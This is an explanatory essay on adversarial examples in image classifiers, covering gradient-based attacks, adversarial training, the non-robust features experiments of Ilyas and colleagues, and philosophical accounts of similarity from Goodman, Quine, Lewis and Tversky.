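# Adversarial examples and non-robust features as evidence that neural networks judge similarity differently from people

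## What adversarial examples are and what it means to find things similar

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a neural network misclassifies it. The best-known one comes from a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the photograph to GoogLeNet, a network that sorts images into a thousand categories, and it labelled the animal a panda with 57.7% confidence. They then shifted the pixel values by about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. The result looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

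Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) identified and named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to a correctly labelled image that would make a network mislabel it. In one demonstration, they took randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet had labelled correctly and made barely visible changes to each until the network labelled them all "ostrich". The search succeeded for every image they tried in every network they studied.

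Most research on adversarial examples treats them as a security problem, but they are also evidence about perception. A system is sensitive to a change if the change alters its response, and invariant to the change if it does not. GoogLeNet was sensitive to a change that people are invariant to. Every system that classifies things has a similarity structure, meaning that it treats some inputs as close together and others as far apart. The panda example suggests that networks and people have different similarity structures, though it does not show how they differ or how deeply.

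### How an attacker finds the change

To a network, an image is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so 3,072 numbers per image. A typical network for ImageNet, the much larger collection behind the panda example, takes in 150,528. The network passes these numbers through layers of weighted sums with simple nonlinear steps in between, and ends with one score $z_k$ for each category $k$. A function named softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

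$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Researchers read $p_k$ as the probability that the network gives to label $k$. The gibbon's 99.3% is a value of $p_k$, and it reflects how far the gibbon score exceeded the other scores. The formula does not guarantee that predictions made with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time.

Standard training adjusts the network's weights, $\theta$, so that it labels its training data correctly. A loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how poorly the network does on an input $x$ with correct label $y$. The loss is usually $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives the correct label, so it is large when that probability is low. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

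An attack uses the same calculus with the weights held still and the image free to move. The gradient now has one entry per pixel value. As Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, explain, the sign of each entry tells the attacker whether to brighten or darken that value, and the fast gradient sign method shifts all of them at once:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

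This pushes the image away from its correct label. To push it towards a particular wrong label, such as "gibbon", the attacker computes the loss for that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it. A single step is fast but crude. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps, recompute the gradient after each one, and pull the image back whenever it moves beyond the permitted distance from the original.

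That distance is the perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, and there are two common ways to measure it. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, every pixel value may change by up to $\epsilon$. The usual figure for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. An $\ell_2$ budget limits the total length of the change, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, where $\delta_i$ is the change to value $i$. A perturbation that uses the whole $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 1.7, well over the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. But the $\ell_2$ budget would let an attacker move a single value halfway from black to white, which the $\ell_\infty$ budget forbids. Both budgets are convenient stand-ins for a measure of what people notice.

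Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that such small changes have large effects because they add up across many pixel values. Suppose a model sums $n$ pixel values with weights of average size $m$. An attacker who moves each value by $\epsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the sum by $\epsilon m n$. With 3,072 values, weights of average size 0.05 and shifts of 8/255, the sum rises by about 4.8. In a simple two-category model, that multiplies the odds of a label by more than a hundred. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out, typically moving the sum by less than 0.1. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way, and the success of their one-step attack is decent evidence for this.

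In early work on adversarial examples, Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, yet a network still labelled 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes a small fraction of that size reduced the accuracy of the networks they targeted to zero.

### Why transfer was a surprise

Each network might have its own accidental weak spots, caused by the random numbers used to start its training. If so, a perturbation made for one network should have little effect on another. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by splitting 60,000 handwritten digits into two halves and training networks on each. They then made perturbations for a network trained on one half and fed the altered digits to a network trained on the other.

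At the smallest size that fooled the original network, the altered digits had a modest effect on the other network, causing an error rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of the same size. When the researchers made the perturbations about half again as large, the error rate rose to 43%, while the rate for enlarged noise was only 2.7%. A network with a different layout, but trained on the same half of the data as the original, had an error rate of 98%. When a perturbation fools a network it wasn't made for, this is called transfer, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples are accidents peculiar to each network.

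Networks also tend to agree on the wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits for a deep network and gave them to a much simpler linear model. Where both erred, the simple model chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. They argued that the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point it reaches, and that different networks trained on the same task learn similar weights and so are vulnerable to perturbations in similar directions. By their own account, this explains a good part of transfer but not all of it. If networks trained on separate images learn the same directions, the images presumably share something that leads to this, which the explanation does not identify. One proposal is that networks learn non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label on natural images but that a perturbation within the budget can reverse.

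### Training against the worst case

The most successful defence puts the attacker inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated its aim in one line:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \underset{(x,y)}{\mathbb{E}} \; \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

The inner part of the formula takes an image $x$ with correct label $y$ and finds the perturbation $\delta$, within the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$, that makes the loss as large as possible. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages that worst loss over all the labelled images the network might be given, and the outer part chooses the weights $\theta$ that make the average as small as possible. In practice, the program attacks each training image with a many-step gradient attack, updates the weights so that the network labels the attacked version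 correctly, and repeats with the updated network. This is called adversarial training, and a network whose labels mostly stay the same under perturbations within a stated budget is called a robust network.

A low value of the inner maximum would guarantee that no allowed perturbation fools the network. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate it with an attack, and the guarantee depends on how close the attack comes to the true value. Mądry and colleagues found some evidence that their attack comes close. When they started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers to suggest that it had missed a much worse perturbation.

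Human judgement enters adversarial training through the set $\mathcal{S}$. Researchers stipulate that a shift of 8/255 leaves a panda a panda because people see no difference; the labelled photographs don't show this. Mądry and colleagues chose $\mathcal{S}$ to capture perceptual similarity, but acknowledged that better measures of it were needed. Adversarial training therefore directly teaches a network one small part of how people judge similarity, which concerns tiny changes to pixels, and experiments are needed to find out whether the network also learns the rest.

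Robustness is still incomplete in 2026, and robust networks are less accurate on unaltered images than standard ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks from the public leaderboard RobustBench with standard networks. The most robust CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under attack at a budget of 8/255. In 2017 the figure under attack was 46%. The best standard network reaches 99.5% on unaltered images, but standard networks typically have almost no resistance to attack. One examined in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) fell from 94.78% to 0% at the same budget. On ImageNet, at half that budget, the robust networks average about 47% under attack. The scores under attack are upper bounds, since a stronger attack could lower them.

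### Goodman, Quine and Lewis on likeness

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a problem with relying on likeness. It applies to the claim that the two panda pictures really are alike and that the network has missed it.

Suppose that every emerald examined before some time $t$ was green. A thing is *grue* if it is green and was examined before $t$, or if it is blue and was not. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green". But the first hypothesis implies that the next emerald will be blue, and the second that it will be green. Goodman called a property "projectible" if its observed cases support predictions about unobserved ones. The puzzle is why green is projectible and grue is not. According to *Projectibility and Science* (Hatef, 2024), Goodman held that nothing in the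 logical form of the two words explains the difference. He explained it by entrenchment, meaning that people have a long record of making predictions with "green" and none of making them with "grue".

A classifier's training images are like the examined emeralds. A great many functions of the pixel values label all of them correctly but differ in how they label other images. Training may produce a different function from the one that the people who collected the labels had in mind.

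The comparison is limited, however, because "All emeralds are grue" fails as soon as somebody digs up a green emerald after $t$, while a standard network keeps labelling new photographs correctly as long as nobody tampers with them. If the network relies on patterns that people would not have chosen, those patterns still have a record of successful prediction, which grue never had.

Goodman later attacked the notion of similarity in an essay that appeared in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020). His central argument is that we can't judge how similar two things are by counting the properties they share. Suppose any class of things counts as a property, which an object has if it belongs to the class. In a world of three objects, any two then share exactly two properties: membership of the class that contains just those two, and membership of the class of all three.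 In a world of $n$ objects, any two share exactly $2^{n-2}$ properties. Because this number is the same for every pair, two photographs of one panda have no more properties in common than a panda and a teapot.

Goodman argued that we can't settle how similar two things are by counting only their important properties, because importance varies with the person and the occasion. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander might group the bags by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the owner by destination. Calling two bags similar conveys almost nothing until we specify how they are similar, and once we have, the word "similar" adds nothing.

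In 1969, W. V. Quine accepted that logic could not pick out the right respects in which to compare things, and he looked to biology instead. In a passage quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Natural kind*, he observed that an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. He argued that the animal must have some such spacing of qualities before it learns anything, because otherwise every stimulus would be equally like every other and no habit could form. In lines reproduced in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he explained that this inborn spacing leads to true predictions because natural selection presumably favoured creatures whose sense of similarity fitted the regularities around them. He added that science goes on to replace this animal sense with better standards.

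In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, David Lewis (1983) agreed with Goodman that any two things share infinitely many properties, and concluded that most properties are useless for explaining resemblance. He held that only a small elite of natural properties are ones "whose sharing makes for resemblance", and that these also account for what things can cause. For Lewis, naturalness comes in degrees, and how natural a property is is a fact about the world that does not depend on any creature. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, give the example that negative charge counts as far more natural than the property of either having negative charge or belonging to a spoon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* describes the sceptical reply that we are merely projecting our own interests onto the world. Hatef raises another difficulty, that nobody can tell whether a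 property is natural simply by inspecting it. Lewis expected physics to identify the most natural properties, but that gives little immediate help with an image of a panda that a network classifies as a gibbon.

The dispute affects how to interpret a network whose similarity judgments differ from people's. On Quine's view, the network has a different spacing of qualities, which came from its training data and design, while ours came from evolution, and the two should be compared by how well each predicts. On Lewis's view, there is also a fact, beyond predictive success, about which spacing is closer to the real resemblances between things, and it may not be ours. On Goodman's view, a spacing is correct only relative to a purpose. The philosopher Cameron Buckner has since applied Goodman's and Quine's ideas to adversarial examples.

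### Three ways for a network to differ from people

"The network judges similarity differently" could mean several things, and a model from psychology helps to separate them. Amos Tversky proposed, as the essay *Similarity* (2010) explains, that the similarity of two objects goes up with the features they share and down with the features that only one of them has:

$$s(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A - B) - \beta f(B - A)$$

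Here $A$ and $B$ are the sets of features that the observer detects in the two objects, $f$ measures how much a set of features counts, and $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights (this $\theta$ is unrelated to a network's weights). Two observers may disagree because they detect different features, or because they weigh the same features differently. One observer may also miss a feature that the other detects, and so treat two objects as the same when the other can tell them apart.

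In machine learning, a feature is any function from an image to a number that a classifier can use, and a network may use features that people do not perceive. The panda example shows that GoogLeNet is sensitive to a certain change, but that sensitivity might be a quirk unrelated to what pandas or gibbons look like. It would be better evidence if the patterns in such perturbations also predicted labels on unaltered photographs. To test this, one could train a new network on images where only those patterns agree with the labels, then test it on normal images. Showing that people do not perceive the patterns requires a separate test, such as asking them to guess which of two labels the network wrongly gave an image. If they do no better than chance, they are probably not perceiving the pattern.

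If those people lean towards the network's answer, even slightly, then human vision can detect the pattern but gives it little weight. It would also support this reading if researchers could reproduce human judgements by reweighting the features a network already has, without adding new ones. A simple case shows that weights alone can make a large difference. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model, which only adds up weighted pixel values that people can also see, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It erred on 1.6% of them. An attack raised its error to 99%, using a perturbation that a person would not readily connect with 3s and 7s.

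The same case shows that features and weights are not sharply distinct. The model's weighted sum is itself a function from images to numbers, so by the usual definition it is a feature, and people do not use it. We can say that the model has a new feature or that it gives old features new weights, depending on the level at which we describe the system. Researchers can still test specific questions, such as whether people respond to a given pattern under given viewing conditions.

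**Missed distinctions.** Adversarial examples reveal changes that matter to networks but not to people. Networks can also ignore changes that matter to people. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* discussed both findings soon after their discovery, and cited work in which a network labelled white noise a lion with near-total confidence. Such cases are easy to produce. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random noise to a network trained on digits, it gave some digit a probability above 50% in 98.35% of cases. The *Notes* inferred from adversarial examples that people and networks have very different feature spaces. That inference was too quick, since giving the same features different weights could have the same effect, but the noise images point to a difference that adversarial examples cannot reveal. To study it, researchers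 need to hold the network's response fixed, vary the image as much as possible, and ask people whether they still see the same thing.

Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure how large this difference is. They started from random noise, adjusted it until a CIFAR-10 network gave a chosen label more than 90% confidence, and estimated how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. The estimate was about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 for a standard network, compared with about 10 for natural photographs in one category. It was about 250 for the most robust networks, and in a few categories some of the images made from noise for these networks began to look like horses, dogs or deer.

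The gap probably overstates the difference between networks and people. The comparison uses the figure for natural photographs as a proxy for human perception instead of testing people, who can also recognise a dog in a drawing or through a good deal of added noise. Starting every search from random noise may also have spread the network's images more widely than another starting point would have. Still, no plausible correction would remove the gap, because most of the network's images look like static and people wouldn't call them dogs.

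## A network trained on images that look mislabelled to people

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested whether a network can learn to classify ordinary photographs from the patterns in adversarial perturbations alone. They perturbed pictures of dogs until a standard network classified them as frogs, labelled the pictures "frog", did the same with every other category, and trained a new network on the result. Every label in this training set would look wrong to a person. The new network still classified 43.7% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing.

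### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for a task with two categories, where each image $x$ has a label $y$ of +1 or −1. They shift and scale every feature $f$ so that it has a mean of zero and a variance of one across all images, since otherwise anyone could make a feature look more useful by multiplying it by a hundred. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho$ above zero, if

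$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho$$

The product $y \cdot f(x)$ is positive when the feature $f(x)$ has the same sign as the label $y$, so its average over ordinary images measures how well the feature predicts the label. For example, a function that measures how furry an animal looks would be useful for telling cats from frogs.

A feature is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma$ above zero, if it remains useful after an attacker has perturbed every image:

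$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of perturbations that the attacker may apply to $x$, and the infimum corresponds to the perturbation that moves the feature furthest towards the wrong label. A useful, non-robust feature has a $\rho$ well above zero but fails the second condition even for $\gamma = 0$, so the attacker can make it point to the wrong label on average.

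Standard training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features. In this framework, a classifier takes a weighted sum of its features and predicts the label from the sign of the sum, and any useful feature helps to lower the loss. Adversarial training computes the loss after the attack, so relying on a feature that the attacker can reverse raises the loss.

Human perception enters these definitions, like adversarial training itself, only through $\Delta$.

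The definition also includes some features that nobody would call hidden patterns. For example, a feature could be the sum of furriness, which is predictive and robust, and a meaningless pixel statistic that an attacker can change at will. As Goh (2019) pointed out in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, such a sum counts as a useful, non-robust feature, because the fur makes it predictive and the statistic makes it fragile. A network that relied only on such mixtures would be vulnerable without having found anything that people miss. One of the experiments can rule out this possibility, which the definition allows.

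### Copying a network's features into other pictures

Nobody can list everything a deep network responds to and remove the fragile parts, so Ilyas and colleagues treated the outputs of the second-to-last layer as the network's features, since the last layer only takes a weighted sum of them. They then tried to make images in which only those features predicted the label.

They began with a robust network, a ResNet-50 (a common design for image classifiers) that they had trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. For each training image $x$, say of a ship, they recorded the feature values $g(x)$. They picked another training image at random, say of a horse, and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps of gradient descent to make its features match:

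$$\min_{x_r} \; \lVert g(x_r) - g(x) \rVert_2$$

The altered horse picture went into the new training set with the label "ship". The method works because the program chose the starting picture at random, without regard to the label. Patterns that the robust network ignores should stay roughly as they were in the horse picture, so they can't be used to predict the label.

As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with a standard network instead of the robust one. The resulting pictures mostly still look like the originals, so a person would see a horse labelled "ship". The researchers then used standard training to train new networks on each set. The table gives the accuracy of these networks, and of two trained on the original images, on CIFAR-10 test images.

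| Training | Unaltered images | Attacked, $\ell_2$ budget 0.25 | Attacked, $\ell_2$ budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, robust set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, control set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Training on the robust set was enough for a network to classify 48% of attacked images correctly at the smaller budget, even though it was never attacked during training. Longer attacks, of up to 2,500 steps, hardly lowered this figure. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) concluded that no ingredient of standard training, such as the network's design or the way it updates its weights, makes vulnerability inevitable, because the same ingredients produced a fairly robust network once the images changed. The results were the same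 when the new network had a different design from the one used to alter the images. This suggests that the altered images don't simply encode the first network's weights, which would be of no use to a network with a different design.

Under attack, the network scored 48% on ordinary test images, still far below the 82% that adversarial training achieved. Ilyas and colleagues traced part of this gap to differences between the altered pictures and ordinary ones. Under attack, the network scored 77% on the robust set it had trained on and 62% on new pictures made the same way.

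In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) replicated the experiment and found that the network trained on the robust set was only 2.0% accurate under attack at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. They then repeated the copying procedure, using the network trained on the robust set as the source of the features. The resulting images looked much like those made with a standard network, which suggests that the network had learned non-robust features even though its training images were made with a robust one. Crawford and colleagues' explanation is that robust features have non-robust features as parts, so a network can learn the parts without the whole. If they are right, the training images alone don't determine which features a network learns, and the robust set contains non-robust features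 too. The robust set is still good evidence that changing only the images can change how vulnerable a network is.

### Dogs labelled as frogs

The relabelled sets test the converse, whether non-robust features are enough to classify by. Ilyas and colleagues built them as follows.

1. Train a standard network on ordinary images.
2. For each training image, choose a target label $t$. In the random set, $t$ is any of the categories with equal probability. In the deterministic set, $t$ is the next category in the list, so that on CIFAR-10 every dog becomes a frog, every frog a horse, and every truck, which comes last, an aeroplane.
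3. Perturb the image with a 100-step attack until the standard network labels it $t$. The $\ell_2$ budget is 0.5 for CIFAR-10.
4. Save the perturbed image with the label $t$.
5. Train a new network on the saved images only, using standard training, and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

They did the same with restricted ImageNet, which keeps only ImageNet's animals and sorts them into nine broad groups such as dogs, birds and insects. Here the change to each image was limited to 3, spread over far more pixels.

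| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Deterministic target labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

When Crawford and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments, they got accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%. The second figure is much lower than the original, but still more than three times chance.

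The deterministic set gives lower accuracy but stronger evidence. With random targets, what people see in a picture is at first unrelated to its label, but the attack may change that slightly. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attacker can shift by only 0.1, so it is clearly robust. The attack raises the feature by 0.1 in every picture whose target is "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 in every picture whose target is "dog". This creates a slight correlation between the feature and the labels, in the same direction as in correctly labelled pictures. A network could learn from that correlation and then classify real cats and dogs well using a feature that people use too.

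With deterministic targets, learning this way gives the wrong answer. Every cat is labelled "dog", so the product of the feature and the assigned label starts at −1, and the attack can only raise it to −0.9. A network that relies on the feature will call real cats dogs. Goh (2019) reports results consistent with this in *Robust Feature Leakage*. A simple classifier restricted to robust features scored 23.5% after learning from the random set, but 6.81%, below chance, after learning from the deterministic one.

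The same reasoning rules out the furriness mixture. An attacker who uses that feature to make a network label a cat "dog" changes only the meaningless pixel statistic and leaves the fur alone. A new network trained on such images would learn to associate cat fur with the label "dog" and would fail on real cats. Ilyas and colleagues argue that, since the new networks did well, at least some of the patterns that the attack reversed must have been predictive in themselves.

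The deterministic set also tested which of two rules a network would learn. It could learn from visible content alone that things that look like dogs are called frogs, a rule that held throughout the set, or it could learn the patterns that the attack had added. Ilyas and colleagues tested the new network on unaltered images. It gave the true label, which matches the added patterns, for 43.7% of them and the shifted label, which matches the visible content, for 16.2%. So it leaned towards the patterns people can't see, even though the visible ones were just as reliable in training. It followed neither rule on the remaining 40%, which suggests that training on the hidden patterns worked less well than ordinary training would have.

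When the researchers made the deterministic set with a robust network instead, the outcome reversed. Small perturbations seldom change a robust network's label, so the attack added little to the images, and the new network learned the visible rule. It gave the shifted label 65.5% of the time and the true one 5.8%. This is perhaps the most convincing control in the paper, because it kept the same kind of pictures, relabelling and perturbation budget and changed only the network that guided the attack.

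The 43.7% accuracy shows that the hidden patterns hold for photographs the network has never seen. They also hold for a later collection of photographs, CIFAR-10.1, which other researchers gathered to check whether CIFAR-10 results carry over to new images. On that test set, the networks trained on the deterministic and random sets scored 44% and 55%. The 43.7% does not measure the share of a normal network's accuracy that comes from non-robust features. In ordinary photographs the visible and hidden patterns agree, and many of them are redundant, so a network could lose one kind and still do well with the other.

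Engstrom and colleagues explain what these results rule out by imagining two worlds. In one, a network happens to give a large weight to a quantity that is irrelevant to real photographs, and an attacker exploits it. A second network trained on the attacked pictures would learn to rely on that quantity too and would then fail on real photographs. In the other, the attacker exploits quantities that do track the labels, and the second network succeeds. The second network did succeed, so irrelevant quantities cannot explain all adversarial examples. They add that such quantities may still explain some. They never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features, or that the data alone are responsible.

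Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel's *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) explains the second network's success by geometry. Natural photographs occupy only a low-dimensional surface within the space of all possible pixel values. This surface can be pictured as a flat horizontal sheet, with pictures of cats and of guacamole scattered across it. Shamir and colleagues argue that training first pulls the boundary between the two labels close to the sheet, then presses shallow dimples into it, so that the boundary passes just below the cats and just above the guacamole. An attacker can then change a cat's label by moving the picture a short way straight down.

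Suppose the boundary runs a distance $d$ from each picture and the attacker moves each picture $2d$ across it. The cats, now labelled "guacamole", lie $2d$ below the sheet, and the guacamole, now labelled "cat", lies $2d$ above it. A second network trained on these pictures also puts its boundary a distance $d$ from them, so it runs $d$ below the cats' original positions and $d$ above the guacamole's. The first network's boundary was in the same place, so the second network labels unaltered cats correctly.

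In this account, the attack moves pictures off the sheet, in a direction along which natural photographs hardly vary. The perturbation then need not contain anything that distinguishes real cats from real guacamole, and "hidden predictive pattern" would be a misleading name for it. Shamir and colleagues don't think their account necessarily contradicts the one based on features. Under both accounts, the second network should succeed, so its success doesn't favour either. Researchers could distinguish them by checking whether unaltered photographs vary along the direction of the perturbation, and whether that variation correlates with their labels.

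### An explanation of transfer

Non-robust features would fill a gap in earlier explanations of why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Two networks trained on separate photographs of the same categories would learn the same fragile patterns, because those patterns occur in both sets of photographs. A perturbation that reverses the patterns for one network would then do the same for the other.

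Ilyas and colleagues predicted from this that the network designs better at picking up the non-robust features a ResNet-50 uses would also be the ones its adversarial examples fool most often. They trained five designs on the deterministic set made with a ResNet-50 and recorded each one's accuracy on unaltered test images. They also measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled standard networks of the same five designs. The designs that learned more from the relabelled pictures were fooled more often. The pattern held when they counted only cases in which the fooled network gave the label the attacker had aimed for.

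Five designs are a small sample, and some may resemble a ResNet-50 more than others in ways that affect both measurements. Some support comes from the converse case. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) made perturbations that do not transfer, and networks could not learn to classify from them.

More recent work suggests that transfer can also come from the way networks store information. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap and a change to one feature disturbs others. This often happens in neural networks. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied it in small networks that had to pick the category with the most evidence after passing the evidence through a layer with too few dimensions. An attacker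 could change a network's answer through many small changes to the evidence, even though the same category still had the most. Some of these changes were to evidence for categories other than the original and new answers. When the layer had enough dimensions to keep the categories separate, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) presents experiments on toy models and a ResNet-18 as strong evidence that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples.

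In Stevinson and colleagues' experiments, how well attacks transferred between separately trained networks depended on how similarly the networks arranged their overlapping features, and that depended on the data. When pieces of evidence occurred independently, each network learned its own arrangement and 5% of attacks transferred. When all the categories were correlated in a fixed pattern, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred.

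Stevinson and colleagues present their superposition account as a complement to that of Ilyas and colleagues, and both accounts hold that transfer starts with regularities in the data. But in the superposition account, the attacker exploits a side effect of compression, and a perturbation can transfer without containing a pattern that predicts the new label. Transfer by itself is therefore weak evidence for hidden predictive patterns, and most of the evidence for them has to come from the relabelled sets.

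### Two ways to measure distance

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a simplified problem in which they could work everything out exactly. Each data point $x$ comes from one of two bell-shaped (Gaussian) clouds with the same spread, one centred on $\mu$ for the label +1 and the other on $-\mu$ for the label −1. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes the spread. The best classifier computes

$$\mathrm{sign}\big(x^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \mu\big)$$

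which, when the coordinates vary independently, gives each coordinate a weight equal to its mean divided by its variance.

Take an example with two coordinates. The first has class means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The second has class means of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The second is a copy of the first at a tenth of the scale, so the two predict equally well, and either one alone gives the right label about 97.7% of the time. Their weights are

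$$\frac{1}{0.5^2} = 4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.1}{0.05^2} = 40$$

and using both raises the accuracy to about 99.8%.

The weighted sum at the centre of the +1 cloud, (1, 0.1), is 4 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 8. An attacker flips the label by pushing the sum below zero. This takes a shift of just over 2 along the first coordinate (8/4 = 2), but only just over 0.2 along the second (8/40 = 0.2). The attacker will therefore shift the second coordinate and end up near (1, −0.1), where the first coordinate is still typical of the +1 cloud but the second is typical of the other cloud. Similarly, the relabelled pictures combine the visible content of a dog with the hidden patterns of a frog.

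Each coordinate, rescaled to a variance of one, has a usefulness of about 0.89. An attacker with a budget of 0.2 can reduce the first coordinate's usefulness only to about 0.72, but can reduce the second's to −0.89. Under the definitions of usefulness, the first coordinate is therefore a robust feature, and the second is a useful, non-robust one.

Two measures of distance are at work here. The attacker's budget uses ordinary length, the $\ell_2$ distance, by which a shift of 2 is ten times as far as a shift of 0.2. The classifier in effect uses a distance that comes from the data, which statisticians call the Mahalanobis distance:

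$$d_{\Sigma}(a,b) = \sqrt{(a-b)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (a-b)}$$

The classifier measures distance in standard deviations. A shift of 2 along the first coordinate and a shift of 0.2 along the second are both four standard deviations, so they count as equally large. Either shift moves a point from the typical value of one class to the typical value of the other. The shift of 0.2 looks tiny to the attacker, but by the classifier's measure it is as large as the difference between the classes.

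Ilyas and colleagues' first theorem makes vulnerability a matter of this mismatch. They consider an attacker who pays a price, set by a constant $C$, for moving a point further, and find that the attack raises the loss of the standard solution by

$$\mathrm{tr}\Big[\big(I + (C\,\Sigma - I)^{-1}\big)^2\Big] - d$$

where $d$ is now the number of coordinates and $I$ is the identity matrix. For a fixed total variance, this is smallest when every coordinate has the same variance, which is when the data's distance and the attacker's distance agree up to a constant factor. With $C = 500$, the increase for the two-coordinate example is about 24. If the same total variance were shared equally between the coordinates, it would be about 0.06.

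Their second theorem describes what adversarial training does in this setting. For budgets that are not too large, the network still learns the true class means, but in place of the true spread $\Sigma$ it learns

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

where $\lambda$ falls as the budget grows. With no budget, $1/\lambda$ is zero and $\Sigma_r$ equals $\Sigma$, so the network measures distance as the data do. As the budget grows, the terms with $1/\lambda$ matter more and $\Sigma_r$ comes to resemble a multiple of $I$, which treats every direction alike, as ordinary length does. Adversarial training therefore blends the data's metric with the attacker's.

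In the example, $\lambda = 20$ corresponds to an attacker who moves points by about 0.22 (this version of the problem limits the average squared length of the shifts). The attacker's best policy is to push every point further from the centre of its own cloud. This stretches deviations along the second coordinate fivefold and those along the first by only 17%, so a network trained on the stretched data learns a standard deviation of 0.25 for the second coordinate instead of 0.05. The weights on the two coordinates change from 4 and 40 to about 2.9 and 1.6. The shortest shift that flips the label at the centre of a cloud grows from 0.20 to 0.92, but accuracy on unattacked points drops from 99.8% to 98.2%. The network becomes more robust by relying much less on the second coordinate, even though that feature was as predictive as the first.

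The direction in which the classifier is most sensitive also changes. In the standard solution, it makes an angle of about 79 degrees with the line joining the two class centres, so the most efficient attack hardly resembles a move from one class to the other. Adversarial training reduces the angle to about 23 degrees. Ilyas and colleagues' third theorem generalises this for the least favourable position of the class centres. They offer it as a reason why the gradients of robust networks look more meaningful to people.

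The attacker's metric here is $\ell_2$, which is only a proxy for what people notice. Shifting a photograph of a striped shirt one pixel sideways can produce a large $\ell_2$ change that a viewer will hardly notice. So the second theorem gives a reason to expect that adversarial training will move a network's similarity judgements closer to $\ell_2$, and closer to ours only to the extent that $\ell_2$ matches what people see.

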